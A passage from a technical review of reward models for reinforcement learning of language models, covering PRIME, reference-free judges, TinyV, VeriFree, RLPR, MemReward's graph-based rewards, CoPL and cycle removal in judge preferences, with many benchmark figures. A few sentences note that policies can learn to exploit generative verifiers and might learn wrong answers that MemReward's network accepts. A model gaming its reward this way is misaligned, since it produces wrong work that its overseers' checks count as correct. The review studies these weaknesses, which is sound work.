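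r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | earlier text) / π_ref(y_t | earlier text)]

where β is a scaling constant, 0.05 in their experiments. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. If the reward model gives it 0.1 instead, the reward is about −0.055.

The reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. It scores a rollout by summing the token rewards, σ turns this sum into a probability of correctness, and the loss is binary cross-entropy. A correct rollout gets a probability of 0.9 when the sum is about 2.2, which requires the logarithms of the ratios to add up to 44. Over 500 tokens this is an average of 0.088, so the reward model gives a typical token about 1.09 times the probability that the reference model does. Training therefore makes the reward model more likely to write correct solutions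 and less likely to write wrong ones, and the tokens whose probabilities change most receive the largest rewards or penalties.

The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which trained such models on 33,000 mathematics questions with eight solutions each and found that adding step labels did not improve them further.

In each PRIME training step, the policy generates four rollouts for each of 256 questions, and a rule-based verifier scores them. PRIME drops questions that are too easy or too hard and computes the token rewards. It updates the reward model on the verifier's scores, then updates the policy using both the token rewards and the scores. Cui and colleagues mainly used the RLOO algorithm, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the other rollouts for the same question and does not divide by the standard deviation.

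After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for RLOO with the verifier's labels alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step also requires running and updating a second model of the same size. With GRPO, the gain was smaller, from 36.1% to 37.8%, and about half of it came from two more correct answers on the 30-question AIME.

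Cui and colleagues also compared updating the reward model online, on the policy's new rollouts, with keeping it fixed. They first trained a reward model on 500,000 additional rollouts from other language models. When they kept it fixed, it was highly accurate at first in telling right from wrong rollouts, but became less accurate as the policy changed. When they updated it during training, its accuracy rose and the policy did better.

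The best policy came from a reward model with no prior reward training. It began as a copy of the initial policy, which also served as the reference model, so at first every ratio was 1 and every token reward was 0. Cui and colleagues suspect that it did better because it was trained only on the rollouts it scored.

PRIME still needs a gold reward for every rollout. Another weakness, which *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out, is that training fits only the score of the complete rollout, while PRIME also uses the scores of unfinished ones. Many ways of distributing credit over the tokens add up to the same total, and the loss does not determine which is right. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the method to agents by training the implicit reward on comparisons between whole attempts. It describes PRIME as limited to right-or-wrong outcomes,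 although Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the outcome reward for programming.

### With and without a reference answer

Judges are considerably more accurate when given a reference answer. In the experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues, a reference answer raised the trained 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from about 81% to about 92%.

But the policies hardly differed. The one trained with reference answers averaged 43.2% on the competition problems, and the one trained without them averaged 43.4%. On physics problems the scores were 19.4% and 18.8%. Both policies did much better than a policy trained on the same problems with a rule-based checker, which reached 35.7%. Even on problems that rules can check easily, the judge without reference answers produced a slightly better policy (41.2%) than the rule-based checker (39.6%).

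This is encouraging for developers who lack reference answers, but the judge was much larger than the policy, with 32 billion parameters against 1.7 billion. Judging becomes harder as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a verifier without reference answers recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The judge also learned from thousands of correctness labels supplied by an even larger model, so the developers still needed labels to train the judge.

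### One reward model for many subjects

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The reward model is a generative verifier that covers many subjects. To test it, they took 638,000 Chinese examination questions, removed the multiple-choice options so that the policy had to write its own answers, and translated the questions into English. The reward model reads only the last line of each rollout, so it cannot penalise bad reasoning.

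The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with three algorithms: GRPO, RLOO, and a version of the older REINFORCE method. Before this training, it answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly. A policy trained directly on the reference answers, without reinforcement learning, answered 23.1% correctly. The table gives the percentage correct after reinforcement learning with each reward.

| Source of reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
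|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference answer | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 7B reward model, verdict | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| 7B reward model, probability | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| 72B teacher, verdict | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| 72B teacher, probability | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |

Probabilities did better than verdicts in every case. With REINFORCE, the gain over exact match was similar across fields, from 6.2 percentage points in the social sciences to 7.9 in the humanities. The small reward model roughly matched its teacher and did better under GRPO. The two models' verdicts were about equally useful under GRPO, so the small model's advantage must have come from its probabilities, perhaps because it had trained on rollouts from the same kind of policy.

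Using probabilities from a model without this training as rewards can make the policy worse. When Su and colleagues used ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for soft rewards, the policy fell to 10.9% with REINFORCE and 0.3% with RLOO, well below where it started. With GRPO it reached 27.1%. They attribute the poor results to underconfidence, because the model gives correct answers very low probabilities even when its verdicts are right. GRPO is less affected because it divides by the standard deviation, which restores the scale of the rewards. But underconfidence alone would normally only slow learning, so it does not fully explain why the policy became worse.

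Graded rewards do not help by themselves either. In an earlier version of the paper, Su and colleagues tried a soft rule-based reward that measured how many words the answer shared with the reference. A wrong answer can share most of its words with the reference. On school mathematics, the policy trained with this reward scored 41.7%, below the untrained policy's 43.4% and far below the 57.2% reached with a right-or-wrong rule.

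The reward model's advantage over exact match grew with the amount of training data. As Su and colleagues increased the number of questions from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with the reward model rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with exact match fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. The reward model also beat exact match by 7.6 to 16.2 points on two datasets with references written by web users or language models.

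The gains were much smaller on established benchmarks. With RLOO, the policy trained with the reward model averaged 50.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the policy trained with exact match. On three general benchmarks, the averages were 34.0% and 31.7%. The gains probably shrank partly because the benchmarks differ from the training questions, but some of the advantage on the examination questions may also have arisen because the teacher graded that test. The reference answers to those questions were only about four words long, and Su and colleagues leave open whether language models judge longer answers as reliably.

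### Small verifiers that correct the rules

Where rules work most of the time, a developer can keep them and use a model only for the cases they miss. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 rollouts that a widely used mathematics checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the rollouts were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those confirmed all but one. Correct answers were most often wrongly rejected because they contained words, were formatted differently, or used different notation for the same thing, such as an inequality instead of an interval.

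Because of these false negatives, the policy can't learn from some useful questions. Early in one training run, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, but only 35% actually had none. The policy had solved the other 15% at least once, yet it learned nothing from them under GRPO.

TinyV is a small language model that looks for false negatives, the correct answers that the rules have rejected. Xu and colleagues report faster training and gains of up to 10% on a benchmark they built from hard-to-verify problems. Gupta and Joshi list a final score of 54.5 with the false negatives repaired and 51.8 without, and this difference is probably a better guide to the typical benefit. The developers state in the project's code repository, uw-nsl's *TinyV*, that it requires 6% more computation. Because TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, it cannot correct false positives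 and may add some.

Other trained verifiers replace the rules completely. *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents a family of models that judge final answers in many subjects, meant for both grading benchmarks and supplying rewards. xVerify is a similar family built for grading. Accurate grading is weak evidence that a model will help in training, as the scalar reward model that led RewardBench 2 shows.

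Whitehouse and colleagues used a comparable model in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that the General-Reasoner project built to compare final answers. The policy's average rose to 37.7% with this verifier, compared with 35.7% with a rule-based checker. But it reached 40.7% with an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B that reasoned before judging, so written reasoning helped more than special training in comparing answers. Gupta and Joshi report that generative verifiers are also easier to fool than scalar ones, and a policy can learn to exploit this.

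### Rewarding the policy's own probability of the answer

A developer with reference answers can also train a policy without a reward model. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) present VeriFree, a method that keeps the policy's reasoning but replaces its answer with the reference answer. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning.

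The justification is simple when only one string of characters counts as correct. Let x be the question, z the reasoning and y* the reference answer. A verifier gives 1 if the policy writes y* and 0 otherwise, so the average reward for the reasoning z is

Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

VeriFree rewards reasoning with the probability that the policy will write the right answer after it. If that probability is 30%, VeriFree always gives a reward of 0.3, whereas a verifier gives a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The average is the same, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy because its reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happened to sample. The method needs one additional pass through the policy and no second model.

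VeriFree's update also trains the policy to write the reference answer, in proportion to the reward. Two earlier methods gave this training full weight regardless of the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends in a total of 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Full weight would teach the policy to write "6" after that reasoning, while VeriFree gives the example very little weight.

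The VeriFree paper compares its method with rewards from the General-Reasoner verifier, using Qwen3 models trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For the model with 8 billion parameters, VeriFree raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with the verifier raised it to 65.9%. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, accuracy was 38.0% with VeriFree and 37.1% with the verifier. The two methods were nearly equal for the model with 1.7 billion parameters.

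These are multiple-choice tests, so each question has exactly one correct string, and the training set contained only reference answers shorter than seven tokens. Free-form answers are harder to score because a correct answer can be written in more than one way. Suppose the reference is "8/5", and after sound reasoning the policy writes "1.6" with probability 0.90 and "8/5" with probability 0.05. The answer is right 95% of the time, but the reward is only 0.05. Worse reasoning that leads to "8/5" 40% of the time and to wrong answers otherwise receives a reward of 0.40, so the update favours it.

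Zhou and colleagues tested the effect by adding equivalent correct answers to a mathematics training set, and results improved slightly. Mathematical answers have relatively few equivalent forms, though, and a rule-based checker could identify them. A medical diagnosis or a legal conclusion can take many more forms, and collecting them would require the kind of verifier the method is meant to avoid.

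*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made the reward less sensitive to wording by averaging an answer's token probabilities instead of multiplying them. A single unlikely token can make the product tiny. In the paper's example, an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging also lets RLPR train on reference answers of any length. When Yu and colleagues went back to the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%.

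RLPR makes two further changes. First, it subtracts the probability that the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The amount subtracted is the same for every rollout to a question, so for algorithms that compare those rollouts, the effect must come from the zeros, which stop the algorithm from ranking pieces of reasoning that all made the reference answer less likely. Second, RLPR drops questions whose rewards vary little between rollouts, which prevents GRPO from magnifying tiny differences. Without either change, accuracy on TheoremQA fell by nearly three points.

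RLPR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Rule-based rewards reached 52.6%, VeriFree reached 49.4%, and the General-Reasoner model, trained with its own verifier, reached 52.0%. VeriFree's low score comes from a reproduction by Yu and colleagues, who used an older model than those Zhou and colleagues used and found the method sensitive to the wording of the prompt. RLPR's advantage over rule-based rewards was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3% against 38.5%. On mathematics questions, where rules already work well, adding the RLPR reward to the rule-based one raised the score on one benchmark by 4.0 points and lowered it on another by 1.0.

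Averaging reduces the problem with paraphrases but does not remove it. Suppose the reference answer is "heart attack" and the reasoning concludes that the patient had a myocardial infarction, another name for a heart attack. The policy might give "heart" a probability of 0.02 and then "attack" 0.95, for an average of 0.485. Reasoning that wrongly concludes the patient had a stroke might give "heart" 0.001 and "attack" 0.95, for an average of 0.476. The correct paraphrase receives barely more reward than the wrong diagnosis, while a rollout that uses the reference's own words could receive 0.95. Both methods can replace a verifier, but they still need a reference answer for every training question.

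## Graph-based reward models

The reward models described so far judge a rollout from its text, sometimes with a reference answer. A graph-based reward model also uses connections between the rollout and other material, such as earlier attempts at similar questions. A graph consists of points, called nodes, and lines, called edges, that join some of them. A node can represent a question, an answer or a person, and an edge can represent the similarity of two questions or a person's preference for an answer.

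Graphs appeal to developers with few labels because a known result for one question may help predict the results for similar questions. For example, a policy that fails one problem about compound interest will probably fail another. But similar questions can differ in difficulty, and rollouts for the same question can be right or wrong, so a useful method has to do more than copy results from one question to its neighbours.

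### From label propagation to message passing

Label propagation, which Zhu and Ghahramani described in 2002, spreads known labels across a graph. Nodes with known labels of 1 or 0 keep them, while every other node starts with a guess and repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by edge strength, until the values stop changing. The averaging rule is fixed, and only labels pass along the edges. Suppose equally strong edges join four questions in a row, A–B–C–D, where A has the label 1, D has the label 0, and B and C start at 0.5. After one round, B is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and C is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. After another, they are 0.625 and 0.375, and they eventually settle at 2/3 and 1/3.

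A graph neural network learns from data how to update each node in a graph. Each node has a list of numbers describing it. In each layer, the network computes a new list for every node by multiplying the node's own list and its neighbours' lists by learned weights and combining the results. Researchers call this message passing. For example, suppose each list is a single number, and a node with the value 0.2 has neighbours with 0.6 and 1.0. If the weights are 0.5 for the node itself and 0.5 for the neighbours' average, its new value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A network with attention also computes a weight for each neighbour. If the first neighbour gets 90% of the weight, the neighbours' average falls to 0.64 and the node's new value to 0.42. One layer gives a node information from its direct neighbours, and a second layer adds information from their neighbours.

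### How MemReward works

MemReward uses a graph neural network to supply rewards for questions without gold labels. Before reinforcement learning starts, the initial policy generates eight rollouts for each labelled question, which are marked right or wrong using an answer key or a set of tests. A small, off-the-shelf sentence encoder then converts the question, the reasoning and the final answer of each rollout into separate embeddings, which are lists of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

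The graph has one node for each question, one for the reasoning in each rollout (a "thinking node") and one for each final answer, so a question with eight rollouts contributes 17 nodes. There are three types of edge:

- Query-query edges connect each question to the seven labelled questions with the most similar embeddings.
- Query-thinking edges connect a question to the reasoning in each of its rollouts.
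- Thinking-answer edges connect each piece of reasoning to the answer it led to.

The network has two attention layers and separate weights for each type of edge. It ends with an improved list of numbers for each node: h_q for the question, h_t for the reasoning and h_a for the answer. The score of a rollout is

score = φ_q(h_q) · φ_r([h_t, h_a]) / √d + b

φ_q and φ_r are learned functions that convert the question and the rollout into lists of d numbers each. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score is high when the lists point in the same direction. If the converted lists were (1, 2) and (0.5, 0.25) and b were −0.2, the score would be 1.0/√2 − 0.2, or about 0.51. The training loss is binary cross-entropy, which requires a probability, so the score presumably passes through the function σ first, although the published formula omits this step.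 In this example, σ would turn 0.51 into 0.62.

During reinforcement learning, rollouts for labelled questions get their gold rewards. For an unlabelled question, MemReward encodes the question and the policy's eight new rollouts, attaches them to the graph through the seven most similar labelled questions, and runs the network. A rollout with a predicted probability above 0.5 gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO then treats predicted and gold rewards alike. The threshold discards the network's confidence, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same reward. Compared with the 0.5 threshold, a threshold of 0.3 lowered the trained policy's average score by 1.2 points, and a threshold of 0.8 lowered it by 0.5 points.

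Luo and colleagues' network takes only embeddings as input, so it does not perform label propagation, although they describe it as propagating rewards from labelled to unlabelled rollouts. A new question receives information along the graph's edges about the content of neighbouring questions and their rollouts, but not their gold rewards. Those rewards affect a prediction only through the network's weights, which were trained to predict them.

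Training the network took 173 seconds, and scoring rollouts with it added only 0.03% to the computation needed for reinforcement learning.

### An example with disagreeing neighbours

One published example is a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Erin made 12 pints of juice and drinks 3 cups a day, and the question is how many days the juice will last. Since 12 pints are 24 cups, the answer is 8 days. The 3-billion-parameter policy generated eight rollouts, five of which were correct.

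The seven nearest labelled questions had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.61, and two came from a different dataset, the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The policy got 5, 3, 0, 3, 4, 4 and 0 rollouts out of eight correct on these questions, or 19 out of 56 in total. A method that averaged these results would score every rollout for the juice question at about 0.34 and reject all eight. MemReward scored the five correct rollouts between 0.58 and 0.77 and the three wrong ones between 0.01 and 0.05, so the threshold classified all eight correctly.

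The network must have distinguished the eight rollouts by their thinking and answer nodes, because they all share the same question and neighbours. A predictor that estimated only the question's difficulty would give every rollout the same reward, leaving GRPO with no training signal. However, Luo and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, and the network's average accuracy is well below eight out of eight.

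### Results with a fifth of the labels

The main experiments used ten datasets: three in mathematics, five in question answering and two in programming. Luo and colleagues compared MemReward with a policy trained on only the labelled 20% of the questions and with one that received gold rewards for all of them. The table gives the percentage of test questions each policy answered correctly. The subject and overall averages weight each dataset by its number of test questions.

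| Policy and subject | 20% gold rewards only | MemReward | 100% gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 77.4 | 80.1 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, question answering | 75.1 | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 64.7 | 63.0 | 73.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B, all** | **75.67** | **77.02** | **79.12** |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 61.5 | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, question answering | 64.5 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
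| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.5 |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, all** | **62.72** | **68.10** | **70.47** |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that MemReward reached 97.3% of the fully labelled score on the larger model and 96.6% on the smaller one. These percentages overstate the benefit of the predictions, because the policy with a fifth of the labels and no predictions already reached 95.6% and 89.0%. A more informative measure is the share of the loss from missing labels that the predictions recovered, which was 39% on the larger model (1.35 of 3.45 points) and 69% on the smaller one (5.38 of 7.75 points). For two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, the shares were 48% and 63%, so there is no clear trend with size.

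The gain on the larger model is small but probably real. In one comparison over all 3,329 test questions, MemReward alone was right on 246 and the partly labelled policy alone was right on 201. Over six runs with different random seeds, the difference was statistically significant for both Qwen models.

Most of the gain came from mathematics. In question answering, the predictions recovered about a fifth of the loss for each model. On MMLU, the smaller policy reached 54.7% with predictions, compared with 53.3% without them and 66.4% with all the labels. In programming, the larger policy did slightly worse with predicted rewards than without them, but this hardly affects the overall average because only 119 of the test questions are on programming.

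Programming also had the weakest predictions. On held-out rollouts from HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks, 69% of the network's predictions were correct, and fewer than half of the programs it accepted passed the tests. The network had only 13 labelled questions from this dataset and 26 from the other programming set, compared with 150 from each of the larger datasets. The embeddings are probably also part of the problem, because a single wrong character can make a program fail but barely changes a 384-number summary of the program's meaning.

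On the larger model, raising the share of gold-labelled data from 20% to 70% increased the average score only from 77.02% to 78.64%. Scores on individual datasets moved up and down, sometimes by ten points. With the same increase in labels, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 30% to 20%, a difference of six answers on its 60-question test set.

### How much the graph contributes

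Luo and colleagues tested simpler ways to fill in the missing rewards. Ordinary label propagation on the same similarity graph brought the larger policy to 75.97%, only 0.30 points above training on the gold labels alone. If the propagation ran only between questions, every rollout for a question would have received the same reward, leaving GRPO no signal to learn from, which would explain the small gain. They also tried self-training, which uses the policy's confidence in its own answers to choose which unlabelled rollouts to reward. This lowered the score to 72.55%, below the result from gold labels alone.

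They also tested MemReward with parts removed or replaced. Without the thinking nodes, the larger policy's mathematics score fell from 80.1% to 77.6%, and its programming score fell from 63.0% to 58.0%. When the network treated all edges alike, the mathematics score fell to 76.4%. Replacing MemReward's network with an ordinary neural network that used no graph lowered the question answering score from 75.6% to 72.0%. According to the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the replacement received only the question's embedding. It therefore also could not tell rollouts apart, so its poor result is weak evidence for the graph.

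The experiments on transfer between subjects give a fairer comparison, because the network without a graph received the same inputs as MemReward's graph network. When both were trained only on question answering and then tested on mathematics rollouts, the graph network was right 84.4% of the time and the other network 71.4%. In the opposite direction, the figures were 82.5% and 75.1%. The graph therefore seems to help considerably, at least on subjects the predictor was not trained on.

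A network trained on one subject also predicted rewards well enough to train a policy on another. A policy reached 80.8% in mathematics with rewards from a network trained without mathematics labels, and another reached 76.8% in question answering with rewards from a network trained only on mathematics. Both scores are slightly higher than MemReward's in the main experiment, where the network had labels from every subject, but these policies each trained on one subject instead of three.

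Labels from the right subject matter surprisingly little, and the accuracy figures suggest a possible reason. The network classified 86.1% of held-out rollouts from the initial policy correctly. It accepted 70.4% of the correct rollouts, and 71.7% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that only about 24% of the rollouts were correct, so rejecting every rollout would have given 76% accuracy. On MMLU the implied share is 19%, lower than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Many rollouts must therefore have failed for some reason other than a wrong choice, perhaps because they left out the required marker before the final answer. A network can learn to recognise missing or malformed answers from labels in any subject. If this one did, some of MemReward's benefit came from teaching the policy to finish its answers properly, and the method would help less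 with a policy that already does so.

The central assumption, that similar questions have similar results, also has only moderate support. In the first version of the paper, a question and its seven nearest neighbours had the same overall result 80% of the time on average, and between 66% and 80% in mathematics. If three quarters of questions have a mostly negative result, two questions chosen at random will agree about 63% of the time. Similar questions agree more often than that, but the difference may be small in mathematics, where MemReward helped most.

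### Labels outside the budget and other limits

The label budget of 20% covers only training questions. Each of the seven larger datasets had 150 labelled training questions, plus 300 labelled validation questions that Luo and colleagues used to choose the best version of the model. Across all ten datasets, 1,108 training questions and 2,217 validation questions had gold labels, which together make up 43% of the questions used before the final test. All the methods had the same validation labels, so the comparison is fair. But a developer who had labels for only 20% of the training questions would have far less evidence for choosing a model, and one who had 3,325 labelled questions might do better to train on most of them.

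The experiments were also small. The policies had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the training set held about 5,500 questions, and rollouts were at most 1,024 tokens long. Some further tests used rewards other than correct answers, but these were limited too. In the test with human preferences, for example, the policy predicted which of two existing chatbot answers people preferred, rather than writing the kind of open-ended response for which labels are hardest to get.

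The network and the sentence encoder stay fixed while the policy changes. The network's accuracy held at 75% to 77% during training, and the policy tolerated a good deal of random error that Luo and colleagues added to the rewards. Neither result shows what would happen if the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the network accepts. This might happen under stronger optimisation pressure or in a run longer than these 410 steps, but the experiments did not test for it. An embedding that summarises a whole chain of reasoning seems vulnerable to this, since wrong reasoning in the right style may have an embedding similar to that of correct reasoning.

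The first version of the MemReward paper reported that, on unfamiliar datasets covering competition mathematics, social reasoning and physical common sense, MemReward outperformed a policy trained with all the gold labels. The scores were 66.96% to 66.07% on the larger model and 62.81% to 62.00% on the smaller. The paper concluded that predicted rewards could improve generalisation beyond full supervision, which would be remarkable because the predictions are imperfect copies of the gold rewards.

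In the current version, Luo and colleagues interpret such results more cautiously, attributing the smaller model's lead in mathematics to competition between subjects during training. The predictions are most reliable in mathematics, so the policy receives a clearer signal there and learns relatively more mathematics. When they raised the share of gold labels to 70% in question answering and programming but left it at 20% in mathematics, scores rose in the first two subjects and fell in mathematics from 72.45% to 70.44%, below the fully labelled policy's 71.63%. They write that this is consistent with a trade-off between tasks, not with predicted rewards being better than true ones.

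That experiment used the familiar datasets, but the same explanation could apply to the unfamiliar ones, where MemReward's lead came almost entirely from competition mathematics. On the other two datasets, the policies were within half a point of each other. For the larger model, the lead was about as large as the variation between runs, and for the smaller model it was less than half that variation. The term "out-of-domain" is also doubtful, because the paper's first version describes scoring questions from these datasets during reinforcement learning. If the policy trained on those scores, the datasets were new only to the reward network.

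### Graphs that connect people with answers

Some other work uses graphs for purposes other than predicting missing labels. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) computes rewards from a knowledge graph, a database of facts whose edges each state a relation between two things. Every training question comes with a correct path through the graph, so the graph serves as the answer key. In *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026), the answer to be scored is a graph showing which AI agents in a team send messages to which others. A graph neural network trained on comparisons predicts how well that layout suits a task.

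*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also addresses scarce labels, but for preferences on which people disagree. An ordinary reward model learns one score for everybody. Learning a score for each person would require many comparisons from each, and most people will provide only a few. Shops and streaming services handle the same problem with collaborative filtering, which recommends to a customer what similar customers liked.

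CoPL's graph has a node for every user and every response. When a user prefers response A to response B, a positive edge connects the user to A and a negative edge connects the user to B. Even if two users never judged the same pair, message passing can relate them through other users and responses. After several layers, the dot product of a user's embedding and a response's embedding predicts how much that user likes that response. CoPL trains the network with the Bradley-Terry loss.

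This network can only score responses that are in the graph. To score new text, CoPL trains a language model as the reward model and gives it the user's list of numbers. The list determines which of eight small sets of extra weights the model uses, so users with similar tastes tend to share the same set. A new user who has judged a few pairs gets a weighted average of the lists of nearby users, with the most weight on those whose predicted preferences best match the new user's choices.

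Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users divided into two or four groups. Each group ranked responses by a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With four groups and 16 comparisons per user, CoPL with a 2-billion-parameter reward model correctly predicted preferences on 62.6% of new pairs. A reward model that ignored differences between users achieved 56.2%, and the best competing personalised method achieved 57.2%. For users who joined after training, CoPL achieved 61.6%. Without the embeddings from the graph, its accuracy fell to 56.8%, so the graph accounted for almost all of the advantage.

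With two groups of simulated users, the ordinary reward model was right on 74.5% of the pairs on which the groups agreed and 49.9% of those on which they disagreed, which is about chance. Its overall accuracy of 61.8% does not show this difference. Simulated users are an easy case for collaborative filtering because everyone in a group follows the same rule, while real people's tastes overlap in less orderly ways. Choi and colleagues did not train a policy on the resulting rewards.

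Choi and colleagues also used the graph to create labels. The graph network predicted preferences between known responses with 85% to 90% accuracy, so they used it to label every pair for every user and trained the language model on those predictions. The resulting reward model was slightly worse than the one trained on the few real comparisons, at 62.8% instead of 63.8% with two groups and 62.3% instead of 62.6% with four. They attribute this to errors in the predicted labels. The extra labels may also have mostly repeated information the reward model already had, since it received each user's list of numbers from the graph. In MemReward, by contrast, the predicted rewards allowed the policy to train on questions that it would otherwise not have used.

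People who are easy to reach or active online may provide more feedback than others, and standard training then learns the preferences of the best-connected groups. *Graph-Preference Learning* uses information about the connections between people to correct for this, so that the reward reflects the intended population.

### Removing contradictions from a judge's preferences

A graph can also help when there are plenty of labels but they contradict each other. A language model that compares answers in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three judgments. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such cycles occur when a language model compares four answers to a question. Across the models tested, cycles appeared on 4.9% of questions on average and on 6.7% at most.

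The Deconflicted Graph Rewards method works on the rollouts for one question at a time. The judge compares every pair, and the method draws an arrow from the winner to the loser unless they tie. It then removes the smallest set of arrows that eliminates all cycles, using exhaustive search for up to ten rollouts and a fast approximation for more. Each rollout's reward is its number of remaining wins minus its number of remaining losses, and GRPO converts these rewards into advantages as usual.

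Suppose that A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. If each response's reward is its wins minus its losses, A and B get +1 each and C and D get −1 each. Every cycle includes D's win over A, so the method removes that edge from the graph. The rewards become +2, +1, −1 and −2, which give advantages of about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. A is no longer tied with B, nor C with D, so the policy now learns to prefer A to B and C to D.

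In some cycles, no single comparison is obviously wrong. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, removing any one arrow breaks the cycle, and the choice of arrow determines which answer ranks first. Counting wins would leave the three answers tied, which seems a fairer summary of the judge's comparisons.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user requests with a 32-billion-parameter judge. The untrained policy scored 49.0 on ArenaHard. Training raised the score to 52.7 with their method, 51.8 with Elo ratings, and 51.4 with simple win rates. Removing arrows at random until no cycle remained gave 51.6, and reversing arrows instead of removing them gave 51.0, compared with 51.2 for leaving the arrows unchanged under the same judging instructions. With a smaller policy and a different training algorithm, their method led on ArenaHard by half a point but trailed win rates on a writing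 test.

These differences are hard to interpret because each score is the highest that a method reached at any step in either of two runs. Picking the best of many noisy measurements overstates all the scores and can easily produce one-point gaps between methods. Most questions also have no cycles, and for those the method gives nearly the same rewards as win rates.

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should check judges for consistency as well as accuracy, and note that counting cycles requires no human labels. However, a judge that produces fewer cycles is not necessarily more accurate. Across the four sets of judging instructions in their data, the most accurate set (85.7%) produced the most cycles (6.7%), and the least accurate (76.8%) produced the fewest (2.3%). Removing cycles also cannot correct an error that a judge makes consistently. For example, a judge that always chose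 the longer answer would produce no cycles to remove.

*Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) also builds a graph over the rollouts for one question, but it connects them by the similarity of the reward model's internal representations, the lists of numbers from which the model computes its final score. Its method, GraphAE, uses these connections to refine the advantages, and it improved on GRPO and two related algorithms with two different policies. The gain came mainly from information in the reward model that its final score leaves out. Edges based only on differences between final scores added little to what GRPO already used, and neither the policy's representations nor reward model representations assigned to the wrong rollouts accounted for the gain.

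### Choosing which answers people compare

Before collecting any labels, a developer can consider which responses people should compare, because that choice determines how well a reward model can relate responses that nobody compared directly. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) represents these relationships with a graph in which every possible response is a node. Some edges join responses that a person has compared, and others join responses that the pretrained model already treats as related, for instance because they have similar meanings.

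The reward model can estimate whether answer A is better than answer D by following a path between them. For example, one rater may have preferred A to B, B may closely resemble C, and another rater may have preferred C to D. Each step adds uncertainty, because raters make mistakes and similar answers are not equally good. Qiu and colleagues measure the distance between two answers by the total uncertainty. Good training data should therefore keep the paths between answers short and reliable.

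Normally a model writes each answer for comparison independently. Qiu and colleagues instead have it write the answers as a tree. The model completes one answer, goes back to an earlier point in the text, and writes a different continuation, repeating this until every branching point has the same number of branches. Each path from the root to a tip is a complete answer, and raters compare pairs of these answers. Many of the answers share an opening, so raters' judgments of one also give information about others with the same opening.

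In their analysis, the tree reduces the reward model's uncertainty by a factor of up to the order of log n / log log n, where n is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that factor by less than half. The result assumes that a trained reward model combines the comparisons about as well as an ideal statistical reasoner would, which real training does not guarantee. In experiments on three language tasks, the tree-based method won an average of 65% of comparisons against the alternatives. It leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged, so a developer who is about to pay for human comparisons could adopt it at little cost.

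## Training with a few real labels and many inferred ones

MemReward and the text-based reward models use a separately trained model to fill in missing rewards. A developer can also infer the missing answer from the policy's own rollouts. If the policy attempts a question many times and one answer keeps coming up, the developer can use that answer as a pseudo-label in place of a verified one. This requires no second model, but it can train the policy to repeat its own mistakes, so several methods use a small set of gold labels to decide which pseudo-labels to trust.

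### Majority voting

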